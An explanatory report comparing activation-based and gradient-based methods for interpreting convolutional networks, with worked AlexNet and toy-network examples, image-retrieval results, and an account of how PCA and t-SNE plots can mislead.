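# Understanding what convolutional networks learn: activation methods and gradient methods compared

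## What a convolutional network computes, and two ways to question it

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and outputs more numbers, typically one score for each category of object. Engineers use these networks to classify photographs and analyse medical scans. A training algorithm starts with random weights, the numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs, and adjusts them over many labelled examples until most of the outputs match the labels, so nobody writes down the rule that separates a leopard from a house cat. Anyone with the trained network's file can read every weight, but the weights don't show what a given number inside the network represents. A branch of research studies this problem.

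Methods for studying what a convolutional network has learned fall into two broad groups. Activation methods run images forward through the network and record the responses. Gradient methods also work backward from a response to the pixels, to find which small changes to the image would alter that response. The two can give conflicting results for the same image, so it matters how each one works and how well it does on cases where the right answer is already known.

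Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other in every layer, have replaced convolutional networks for some tasks, but convolutional designs remain competitive in 2026. For example, *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), a system that detects changes between satellite or aerial images, uses a convolutional network called ConvNeXt because it did substantially better in that system than the transformers tested.

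### From pixels to a class score

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented the network now called AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to choose among 1,000 categories. The averaged predictions of seven such networks won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The top-5 error rate is the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five most probable labels. AlexNet is a convenient example because it is small by present standards. The paper's later reprint in *Communications of the ACM* gives the size of every layer, so a reader can follow an image through the whole network.

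The input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue, making 150,528 numbers in total. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3, or 363, weights. In a convolution, the network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then repeats this across the image, moving the filter four pixels at a time.

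Each filter produces a 55 × 55 grid of results called a channel (often called a "feature map"). Each number in the grid is the output of one neuron. The neurons in a channel share the same weights and differ only in the part of the image they cover. Sharing greatly reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 290,400 neurons but fewer than 35,000 weights, whereas a single neuron connected to the whole image would need 150,528. This reduction relies on the assumptions that a pattern worth detecting in one part of an image is worth detecting elsewhere, and that nearby pixels matter most to each other.

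The network next applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each sum. ReLU(x) = max(0, x) keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. Without this nonlinear step, the layers together would only compute weighted sums of the input, however many layers there were. In this report, "unit" means either a single neuron or a whole channel, with the channel's activations averaged or maximised over positions.

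Pooling shrinks the grids. AlexNet takes the largest activation in each 3 × 3 window and places the windows two steps apart, so a 55 × 55 channel becomes 27 × 27. The pooled value keeps the filter's strongest response in the window but not its exact location.

Four more convolutional layers follow, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, with pooling after the second and the fifth. The region of the input image that can affect a neuron is called its receptive field. It grows from layer to layer, and its size follows from the filter sizes and steps. A first-layer neuron covers 11 pixels across. A pooled value depends on three neighbouring neurons spaced four pixels apart, so it covers 11 + 2 × 4 = 19. A second-layer filter spans five pooled values spaced eight pixels apart, so it covers 19 + 4 × 8 = 51. The same arithmetic gives 99, 131 and 163 pixels for the third, fourth and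 fifth layers, so a fifth-layer neuron can depend on nearly three quarters of the image's width.

After the last pooling step, 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers remain. They feed into two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron in these layers takes input from every number in the layer below, so it no longer corresponds to a particular place in the image. The list of all the activations in one layer for one image is called a feature vector. The second fully connected layer, which is the last hidden layer, produces a feature vector of 4,096 numbers. Any information AlexNet uses to tell its categories apart has to pass through these numbers.

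The final layer computes 1,000 weighted sums of the feature vector, one per category. Each is a class score, also called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For class c with score S_c,

P_c = exp(S_c) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2) + … + exp(S_1000)).

If a network has three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.67. If only the second score drops, from 1 to −1, the first class's probability rises to 0.84 even though its own score is still 2. A method that tracks a class's probability can therefore pick up evidence against rival classes, which a method that tracks its score will miss.

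### A network with two pixels

AlexNet has about 60 million weights and biases, and no one can work through it by hand. The following network has an image of two pixels, x1 on the left and x2 on the right, each normally between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

S = 3 h1 + h2

This network has only two input pixels, too few to slide a filter over, so it corresponds to the upper, fully connected part of a real network. The neurons h1 and h2 form its hidden layer, and S is the score of its only class. The formulas show that the activation of h1 is above zero only when the two brightnesses add up to more than 1, and that of h2 only when the left pixel is brighter than the right. Readers can check the output of an interpretation method against these two facts.

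Two images will serve as the standard cases, A = (0.9, 0.8) and B = (0.6, 0.9).

| Step | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum inside h1 | 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 | 0.6 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.5 |
| h1 after ReLU | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sum inside h2 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 |
| h2 after ReLU | 0.1 | 0 |
| Feature vector (h1, h2) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Class score S | 3 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 2.2 | 3 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

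For image B, the ReLU discards how far the second sum was below zero. The image (0.5, 1.0) has a second sum of −0.5 and gets the same feature vector and score as B. Real networks lose information this way at hundreds of thousands of neurons.

### Filters as pictures

The obvious way to find out what a network has learned is to look at its weights, and this works in the first layer. A first-layer AlexNet filter has the shape 11 × 11 × 3, so it can be drawn as a tiny colour image. Because some of the weights are negative, drawing the filter requires shifting and scaling them into the range that a screen can display.

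The resulting picture has a definite meaning. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto put the rule simply: a first-layer neuron responds most when the patch of image beneath it looks like its weights. More exactly, among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the largest weighted sum comes from the patch that is proportional to the filter. (The rule allows for negative values in the patch, and AlexNet's input has them, because Krizhevsky and colleagues subtract the training average from each pixel.)

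Krizhevsky and colleagues plotted their 96 filters and found striped patterns of various widths and orientations, along with coloured blobs. The striped filters respond to edges and fine texture running in one direction. The team had split the network across two graphics processors, with half of the filters on each and only limited connections between the halves. In every training run, whatever the random starting weights, the filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely specific to it.

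Such pictures can help improve a network's design. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that AlexNet's first-layer filters showed very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. When they projected the second layer back to pixels with their own method, they also saw artefacts, which they traced to the four-pixel step. They cut the filters to 7 × 7 and the step to two pixels. Top-5 error on the ImageNet validation images fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5% in the new network. These changes may not account for the whole gain, because the new network also removed the split between two processors.

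This approach does not work above the first layer. A second-layer filter in AlexNet measures 5 × 5 × 48, where 48 is the number of first-layer channels on the same processor, and 48 channels cannot be shown as red, green and blue. One can instead draw each slice as a separate grey square. Krishna (2025) does this in *Interpretability*, a University of Washington lecture, for a small network whose second layer has 20 filters with 16 slices each, 320 squares in all, and remarks that filters at higher layers are "not that interesting" to look at.

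The squares are very hard to interpret because a weight in the second layer applies to the response of an earlier filter. A bright spot in slice 17 means only that the neuron's sum goes up when filter 17 responds at that spot. The pictures of the earlier filters can't be added up into one composite image, because ReLU and pooling make the set of contributing neurons depend on the input image. Even in the two-pixel network, h2 contributes to the score for image A but not to the score for image B, so no single pair of pixel weights describes both. As Zeiler and Fergus note, researchers who visualised features had mostly kept to the first layer for this reason, and interpreting deeper layers requires running the network.

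### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass computes all the layers, from the pixels up to the scores. A backward pass goes the other way. It comes from training, where an algorithm called backpropagation starts at the output and moves down layer by layer. It uses the chain rule of calculus to compute how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

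In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the same algorithm to a trained network, keeping the weights fixed and computing derivatives all the way back to the image. Three rules cover most of this backward pass. At a convolution, it spreads each neuron's derivative over its inputs in proportion to the weights. At a ReLU, it passes the derivative through where the sum was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. In image B, for example, the sum inside h2 is −0.3, so a tiny change to either pixel leaves h2 at zero. At a max-pooling step, the whole derivative goes to the position that held the maximum.

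The backward pass ends with the input gradient, the derivative of a score or activation with respect to each pixel value. For AlexNet, one backward pass computes all 150,528 derivatives. Estimating them by changing one input value at a time would take more than 150,000 forward passes. When Simonyan and colleagues synthesised images for a class, they started from the class score before softmax, because a procedure can raise a probability merely by lowering the other scores, as in the three-class example.

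The two groups of methods differ in whether they use a backward pass. Activation methods need only forward passes. Some of them need only the final output, so a person could apply them to a network on somebody else's server, while others need the activations of an inner layer. Gradient methods need the weights and the full chain of operations. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, draw a similar contrast between treating the network as a black box and treating it as a white box.

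The two groups of methods also differ in the size of the change they can handle. An activation method records responses to specific images, which can differ from each other by any amount. An input gradient is a slope at one image, so it predicts the effect of a very small change but can be badly wrong about a large one.

Other sources divide the methods differently. *Visualizing and understanding CNNs* (2024), a set of class notes from a University of Michigan course, uses the headings "Activations" and "Gradients" but lists saliency under both. Grün and colleagues sort methods by goal as well as algorithm into three categories: methods that modify the input and watch the output, methods that trace a response back to the pixels, and methods that reconstruct an input. The last category includes both gradient-based image synthesis and a technique that swaps in patches from other images with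 similar activations, which needs only forward passes. Whether a method uses a backward pass is a cruder test, but it is hard to apply inconsistently. Under this test, methods that multiply activations by gradients count as gradient methods.

Independently of the first division, methods also differ in whether they concern one image, one unit, or a whole layer or class. Simonyan and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they synthesise a picture of a class as a whole but compute each saliency map for a particular photograph.

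| What the method examines | Activation methods | Gradient methods |
|---|---|---|
| One image | Occlusion map: cover parts of the image and record the fall in the score | Saliency map: show the size of the input gradient at each pixel |
| One unit | Maximally activating patches: find the real image crops that excite it most | Feature visualisation: synthesise an image that excites it |
| A whole layer or class | Nearest neighbours and dimensionality reduction: compare the feature vectors of many images | Class visualisation and fooling images: synthesise an image with a high score or probability for the class |

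Methods in the same row address roughly the same question, so a conflict between them needs an explanation. If an occlusion map highlights a dog's face and the saliency map for the same photograph highlights the grass, the maps may differ because occlusion tests a large change to the image while saliency measures the effect of a tiny one, or one of the maps may be misleading. Results from methods in different rows can differ without conflicting. For example, a channel may respond most strongly to dog faces across a whole dataset and still contribute almost nothing to the score of a particular dog photograph.

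## Nearest neighbours: which images the network treats as alike

Nearest-neighbour retrieval takes a query image and finds the images in a collection whose feature vectors are closest to the query's. If the closest images to a photograph of an elephant show elephants in other poses, the layer's activations depend more on the animal than on its pose. The researcher judges this by looking at the photographs, without having to interpret each of the 4,096 numbers in a feature vector.

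The researcher picks a layer, runs every image in the collection through the network, and stores that layer's activations for each image as a feature vector. The query image goes through the same network. A program then computes the distance between the query's vector and each stored one, and returns the images with the smallest distances. This comparison uses every number in the vector, unlike a two-dimensional map of the collection.

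### Two measures of distance

Most retrieval work uses one of two measures. For feature vectors u and v with n entries each, the Euclidean distance (also called L2) is

d(u, v) = √((u_1 − v_1)² + … + (u_n − v_n)²).

The cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u_1 v_1 + … + u_n v_n) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u, √(u_1² + … + u_n²). It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

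Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can pick different neighbours. In the two-pixel network, image A has the feature vector (0.7, 0.1) and image B has (0.5, 0). A third image, with pixel values (0.7, 0.65), has the feature vector (0.35, 0.05), which is half of A's. B is A's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance (0.22, against 0.35 for the third image), but the third image is nearest by cosine similarity (1, against 0.99 for B). If a program first divides every feature vector by its length, both measures rank the images identically, because the distance d between two vectors u and v then satisfies d² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

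Neither formula comes from the network, so images are alike only under the measure the researcher chose. Euclidean distance, for example, weights h1 and h2 equally, while the score S = 3 h1 + h2 gives h1 three times the weight of h2. The feature vectors (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2) are equally far from A's, but the change in h1 raises the score by 0.3 and the change in h2 raises it by only 0.1.

### What AlexNet's neighbours have in common

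In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues took five test images and found the training images closest to each by Euclidean distance in the last hidden layer. These mostly showed the same kind of object as the test image but were generally not close to it in pixels. The dogs and elephants, for instance, appeared in different poses. Krishna teaches the method by comparing these results with neighbours found from the pixels alone.

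Pixel distance compares brightness position by position, so moving a dog slightly to the left changes many of the values around its outline. The background also affects the distance because it often fills much of the photograph. Two different animals on the same lawn can be closer in pixels than the same animal photographed on grass and on snow. The AlexNet neighbours suggest that training made the last hidden layer much less sensitive to pose than the pixels are. They are weaker evidence about background, because Krizhevsky and colleagues did not vary the background while keeping the object fixed.

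We can see how such a change of neighbours happens in the two-pixel network by comparing the query image (0.2, 0.5) with two other images.

| Image | Feature vector | Pixel distance from query | Feature distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5), the query | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.7) | (0.1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.54 | 0 |

In pixels, (0.4, 0.7) is the nearer image. In features, the completely black image (0, 0) is nearer, and in fact indistinguishable from the query. Neither image has a positive sum inside h1 or h2, so the ReLUs output zero for both. The same happens for every image whose brightnesses add up to 1 or less and whose left pixel is no brighter than its right, which is a quarter of all possible images. Someone who had never seen the formulas could discover this loss of information by retrieval, on finding a black image returned as a perfect match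 for a grey one. (Cosine similarity would not work here, because it is undefined for a vector of zeros.)

### Retrieval scores

Five queries can only illustrate which images the network treats as alike; measuring this requires many queries with known correct answers. Babenko, Slesarev and colleagues (2014) made such a measurement in *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval*, using their own copy of AlexNet, trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. They divided each feature vector by its length and ranked images by Euclidean distance. Their test collections contained several photographs of each scene, building or object, and a retrieved image counted as correct only if it showed the same one as the query.

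The usual score for such tests is mean average precision, or mAP. For each correct image, one calculates the share of results up to and including its rank that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's average precision. If a query has two correct images, ranked 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all queries, and a perfect score is 1.

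| Layer | Numbers per image | Holidays: vacation scenes (mAP) | Oxford: buildings (mAP) | Kentucky: small objects (correct images in top 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, last convolutional | 9,216 | 0.690 | 0.389 | 3.09 |
| 6, first fully connected | 4,096 | 0.749 | 0.435 | 3.43 |
| 7, last hidden | 4,096 | 0.736 | 0.430 | 3.39 |

The best earlier systems in Babenko and colleagues' comparison, which researchers had designed largely by hand, scored higher on all three collections (0.774, 0.676 and 3.76). Still, AlexNet's training had never required it to tell one building from another of the same kind, so its features held more information than it needed to predict the training labels. The features worked less well on sideways photographs. Babenko and colleagues rotated those in the Holidays collection upright before the test, and in most settings the score was about 0.03 lower when they did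 not.

Retraining changed which images the network treated as alike. After further training on 213,678 photographs of 672 landmarks, the layer-6 score rose from 0.435 to 0.545 on the Oxford buildings but fell from 3.43 to 3.29 on the Kentucky objects. Training on turntable views of household objects instead raised the Kentucky score to 3.56 and lowered the Oxford score to 0.393. Training on a collection called SUN brought no improvement, apparently because each of its classes groups different places with the same use, so the network gets little training in telling those places apart.

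Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, ran similar tests with OverFeat, a network built much like AlexNet. Comparing one vector per image gave an mAP of 32.2% on the Oxford buildings. They then cut the images into overlapping patches of several sizes, computed a vector for each, and matched every query patch to its closest counterpart in the other image. The score rose to 55.6%, and further processing of the vectors raised it to 68.0%. All three results used the same OverFeat weights, so a poor retrieval score may be due to the comparison method rather than a network's failure to learn the relevant features.

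Recent benchmarks are much harder. For *ILIAS*, Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) mixed photographs of 1,000 particular objects with roughly 100 million others. They chose objects that had not publicly existed before 2014, the year the other photographs were collected, so that none of those photographs could be an unlabelled correct answer. ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, scored an mAP of 1.7% by cosine similarity. A large ConvNeXt scored 2.2% after training on ImageNet labels and 9.6% after training on two billion images with captions, though the second version also took larger input images. SigLIP2, a vision transformer trained on images and text, did best, at 20.8%. Adding one trained linear layer on top, with the rest of the model unchanged, raised its score to 31.3%. As with OverFeat, much of the useful information was already in the features,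 but comparing them directly did not make full use of it.

The score also depends on the collection. With another vision transformer, SigLIP, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues obtained 41.8% against five million random photographs, 34.3% against five million chosen to resemble the query objects, and 28.9% against the full hundred million. Neighbours are only the closest images available, so a query of a rare animal will return something even if the collection has no picture of that animal. The result may look like an error by the network when the cause is a gap in the collection.

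### Which layer to use

Babenko and colleagues got their best results two levels below the output. They suspected that the top layers were too specialised for classification, while the lower ones still varied too much with incidental changes such as viewpoint. No layer was best for every query. They show one Holidays query on which layer 5 did best, presumably because matching it depends on texture, and another on which layer 7 did best, presumably because matching it depends on what kind of thing is in the picture.

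*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) separates these two kinds of likeness in a system that retrieves images from brain signals. Accuracy at finding the right concept rose steadily with the depth of the image layer used, but accuracy at finding the exact image peaked at an intermediate layer and fell sharply at the last one. The paper attributes this drop to a loss of texture. For an ostrich, the intermediate layer returned the correct picture first, but also a crib and a table, which have slender legs like the bird's. A review of earlier work in *Rethinking Fisher Vectors for Second-order Multi-scale Deep Feature Aggregation* (2026) also reports that intermediate layers did better than final ones at finding a particular scene.

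The best layer depends on the kind of likeness a researcher wants to study. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025), which uses deep features to compare data visualisations, notes that there is no broad consensus on where in a network to extract them. Neighbours from a single layer are evidence only about that layer, so a claim about the whole network needs evidence from several layers.

### When a few numbers dominate

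Both distance formulas let large entries outweigh small ones. For example, the feature vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the first entry they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. If the first entry is about 10 for every image in the collection, it makes all of them look alike while carrying almost no information. Euclidean distance on the raw vectors avoids this problem because a constant entry cancels in the subtraction, but a large entry that varies from image to image can still dominate the distance.

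*ANSEL Photobot* (2023) describes a robot photographer that chose its pictures by comparing them with written phrases, using features from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Two entries in the feature vectors were far larger than the rest, and frames with high values in those entries came out as similar to every phrase. The most extreme frame was of very poor quality. Setting entries above 0.3 in magnitude to zero and rescaling the vectors made such frames less dominant.

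*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a family of vision models trained without labels, reports that some entries in the feature vectors stay high across different images and grow in deeper layers. The final normalisation step shrinks these entries, and the paper recommends applying it before using the last layer's features. This step may not suit earlier layers, so a careless comparison between layers could partly measure how well each was normalised.

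Research on text has examined the cause more closely. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such entries "rogue dimensions" and showed that they dominate cosine similarity in language models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares distance measures on nineteen text encoders. Where a few entries dominated, measures based on ranks or absolute differences did better than cosine, and removing those entries showed that they caused the gap. Most of this evidence comes from transformers and text models, so it does not establish how common the problem is in convolutional networks. A researcher can easily check for it by rescaling each entry by its spread across the collection and seeing whether the neighbours change.

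### What retrieval leaves unexplained

A list of neighbours does not show which property made the images close. If every neighbour of a wolf photograph shows a wolf in snow, the network could be matching the wolf, the snow or both.

Kargın (2026), in *Which Dwarf Is This?*, tested one such hidden influence, the photographer, on 1,691 photographs of 306 bronze dwarf statues in Wrocław, many of which look nearly the same. With features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the nearest photograph showed the right statue for 93.1% of queries. When Kargın removed all other photographs by the query's own photographer, accuracy was 81.8%. Some of the matches may therefore have rested on a shared viewpoint, visit or camera. The two figures cover different queries, because 125 statues had been photographed by only one person and were left out of the second test. Removing photographs also lowers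 accuracy whoever took them, so Kargın ran a control that removed the same number at random, and attributed only the gap between the control and the second test to the photographer. In one correct match, the right group of pillar dwarves won by a margin in the third decimal place, and the closest photograph showed a different figure from the one in the query.

An object's size and surroundings also affect the match. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues found that small objects and cluttered scenes are major weaknesses of current models. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) examines searches in which the object fills a different share of the query image than of the stored image. Correcting the query for this mismatch raised mAP on the hard queries of two building collections by 1.6 and 1.3 points.

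Comparing parts of images helps narrow down why the network treats two images as alike. *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) stores vectors for a grid of patches at several scales, so that each match points to a region. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (2025) matches features between two images to show which parts correspond. In that paper, middle layers generally gave the clearest pictures, while later layers usually scored better on the paper's own measures. Even when the matched region is correct, it doesn't show whether colour, texture or shape produced the match. Researchers have also compared how well whole-image neighbours and heatmaps help people.

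The features that neighbours share may also have no effect on the network's answer. If the weight on h2 in the two-pixel network were 0, so that S = 3 h1, the feature vectors and neighbours would stay the same, but h2 would no longer affect the score. Something similar seems to happen in AlexNet. When Babenko and colleagues used the class outputs as feature vectors, the Holidays score was about 0.02 below that of layer 5, and so well below that of layer 6. Layer 6 thus contains details that help distinguish scenes but largely disappear by the time the network produces its answer.

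## Dimensionality reduction: drawing the whole feature space

Retrieval shows the neighbours of one image at a time. To see how a network arranges a whole collection, researchers draw a scatter plot with one point per image, placing images with similar feature vectors close together. For AlexNet's last hidden layer, this means reducing each image's 4,096 numbers to two coordinates, a step called dimensionality reduction. The plot may reveal groups that nobody thought to look for, but two coordinates cannot preserve all the distances among thousands of feature vectors. Methods differ in which distances they distort, so what a reader can safely conclude from a plot depends on the method used.

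### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis, or PCA, projects the feature vectors onto the flat plane along which they vary most. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the average feature vector from every feature vector, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix. Its entry for two activations is the average, over all images, of the product of their centred values.
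3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. The stretching factor, or eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along that direction.
4. Keep the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and use each image's position along them as its coordinates.

Wallace (2020), in *Dimensionality reduction 2*, takes the top two eigenvectors because no other two directions keep more variance. The share of variance kept is the sum of the two largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them.

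The two-pixel network has only two hidden activations, so the smallest possible example reduces two numbers to one. Here are the three images used earlier to compare distance measures.

| Image | Feature vector | After centring | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.9, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.183, 0.05) | 0.19 |
| B = (0.6, 0.9) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.017, −0.05) | −0.02 |
| (0.7, 0.65) | (0.35, 0.05) | (−0.167, 0) | −0.16 |

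The variance of h1 is 0.0206, that of h2 is 0.0017, and their covariance is 0.0033. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.0211 and 0.0011, so projecting the points onto a line in the direction (0.99, 0.17) keeps 95% of the variance. B and the third image are 0.16 apart in feature space but only 0.14 apart on the line. A projection like this can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so two points far apart in a PCA plot are at least that far apart in feature space. Two points that touch in the plot may still be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

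A two-dimensional PCA plot leaves out more of a layer's variance when that variance is spread more evenly across directions. If it were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the plot would keep about 0.05% of it. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape*, a review of methods for gene data, notes that PCA is not very useful for plotting when many components share the variance. As with nearest neighbours, the activations that most influence the plot may have little effect on the class score.

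### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA gives priority to keeping dissimilar images apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, wanted instead to keep similar images together. Their method, t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, first turns distances into probabilities. For image i, the probability of picking image j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

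where d_ij is the Euclidean distance between their feature vectors and the sum runs over all images except i. The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, of width σ_i.

Suppose an image has only two possible neighbors, at squared distances 1 and 4, and σ = 1. The numerators are exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−2) = 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, 0.742, gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

The user sets σ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours each image should have. Perplexity is defined as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. In the example H is 0.69, so the perplexity is 1.6. Widening the bell curve to σ = 2 makes the probabilities more equal, 0.59 and 0.41, and raises the perplexity to 1.97. The program searches for the σ_i that gives every image the same perplexity, so images in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated images get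 wide ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities. The program then averages the two directions, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n images, so each pair has a single probability.

The plot gets its own set of probabilities. For plotted points y_i and y_j,

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)^(−1) / Σ (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)^(−1),

with the sum taken over all pairs. This curve is a Student-t distribution, which falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose it because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions eleven points can all be equally far from one another, but on a plane only three can. With a Gaussian in the plot as well, many weak attractions between moderately distant images crush the points together in the middle. The slower curve lets those images move further out. In the example, the nearer neighbour is 4.5 times as probable as the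 other. If it sits at a plotted distance of 1, the other must sit at 2.8 to produce the same ratio, although its real distance is only 2.

Finally, the program moves the points to make the two sets of probabilities agree. It minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

C = Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij),

which is zero only when they match exactly. A pair with a large p_ij and a small q_ij, meaning similar images plotted far apart, adds a lot to C. A pair with p_ij near zero adds almost nothing wherever its points lie, so the reverse mistake costs much less. The derivative of C with respect to a plotted point is

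4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²).

Each term in the t-SNE gradient acts like a spring between two points, pulling them together if p_ij exceeds q_ij and pushing them apart otherwise. Starting from random positions, van der Maaten and Hinton took 1,000 small steps against this gradient. These steps change only the plotted coordinates, not the images or feature vectors, and no derivative passes through the network, so t-SNE is an activation method even though it uses gradient descent.

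Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on raw pixels, first using PCA to reduce each of 6,000 handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 30. The ten digits separated almost perfectly, although the labels were used only to colour the points. On a collection of faces, some people's ten photographs split into two groups, usually because the head was turned or the person had put on glasses. A clear group in a plot may therefore correspond to a pose rather than a category.

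UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) is the main alternative to t-SNE. It builds a weighted graph that links each image to its k nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in the plot to minimise the cross-entropy (another measure of mismatch) between that graph and a similar one for the plot. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, UMAP runs faster than t-SNE, handles larger collections and arguably preserves more of the overall layout.

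### What the plots showed about convolutional features

In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues used t-SNE to compare an early and a late layer of their own copy of AlexNet. They plotted ImageNet validation images, which the network had not seen in training, and coloured the points by broad categories such as indoor and outdoor. Features from the first pooling layer did not clearly group by category, but features from layer 6, the first fully connected layer, did. Two kinds of hand-designed features formed clusters that did not match the categories.

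The layer-6 features also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a separate collection of scene photographs, although nobody had trained the network on that distinction. Donahue and colleagues took the result as a sign that the features would be useful for new tasks. However, the ImageNet training had already given the network some relevant information, since many ImageNet objects occur mostly indoors or mostly outdoors.

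Coloured dots can only reveal groupings for which the researcher has labels. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy drew the photographs themselves, placing 50,000 ImageNet validation images according to their 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. A viewer can then look for unlabelled similarities, such as shared colours, backgrounds or poses. In one version, Karpathy filled every position on a square grid with the nearest image, which stretched the corners because the original layout was roughly round. Filling the gaps also hides how different two adjacent photographs may be, so Karpathy coloured the border between them by the distance between their full feature vectors, from black for close to bright red for far.

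### Cluster sizes, gaps and clusters in noise

The safest way to learn what a t-SNE plot can show is to plot data whose structure is known. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) does this with a series of artificial examples.

In one example, t-SNE plots showed two clusters at about the same size, although one was ten times as spread out as the other. This happens because, to keep the perplexity fixed, t-SNE widens σ in sparse regions and narrows it in dense ones, which evens out the density. So if photographs of cats form a larger patch than photographs of trucks, we can't conclude that the network represents cats with more variety.

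Distances between clusters were unreliable too. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this arrangement, but at lower values the clusters looked equally spaced. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. Real collections have clusters of many sizes, so a single perplexity may not reproduce all the distances correctly. A plot that puts dogs nearer to cats than to cars is weak evidence that their feature vectors are arranged the same way. Averaging the original distances between the groups is an easy check.

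t-SNE plots can also show clusters when the data have none. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single 100-dimensional Gaussian, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot showed clear clumps. At a perplexity of 30 the points were spread almost evenly, which is closer to the truth. Someone who adjusts the perplexity until a pattern appears could easily choose the plot with clumps.

Because C has many local minima, the plot also depends on the random starting positions. When the same team plotted a knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2, two runs gave a circle and three broke the loop in different places. Five runs at a perplexity of 50 looked identical. Repeating the plot can reveal distortions that vary between runs, but not those that the method produces every time.

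### How strong the clusters really are

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) reviews earlier theorems establishing that t-SNE will show clusters if the data contain sufficiently well-separated, roughly round ones. It also proves that the converse is false, so a plot with clear clusters does not imply well-separated data.

The proof relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the worked example, adding 100 to both squared distances makes them 101 and 104. Both numerators shrink by the same factor, exp(−50), so the probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The actual distances, however, change from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the farther neighbour goes from being twice as far away as the nearer one to only 1.5% farther. t-SNE uses only the probabilities, so it draws the same plot in both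 cases.

Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. An image's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. In the example, if the nearer neighbour is in the image's own cluster and the other neighbour is in a different one, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.015. The general theorem is that for any clustered dataset, there is another with the same t-SNE plots and a silhouette score arbitrarily close to zero.

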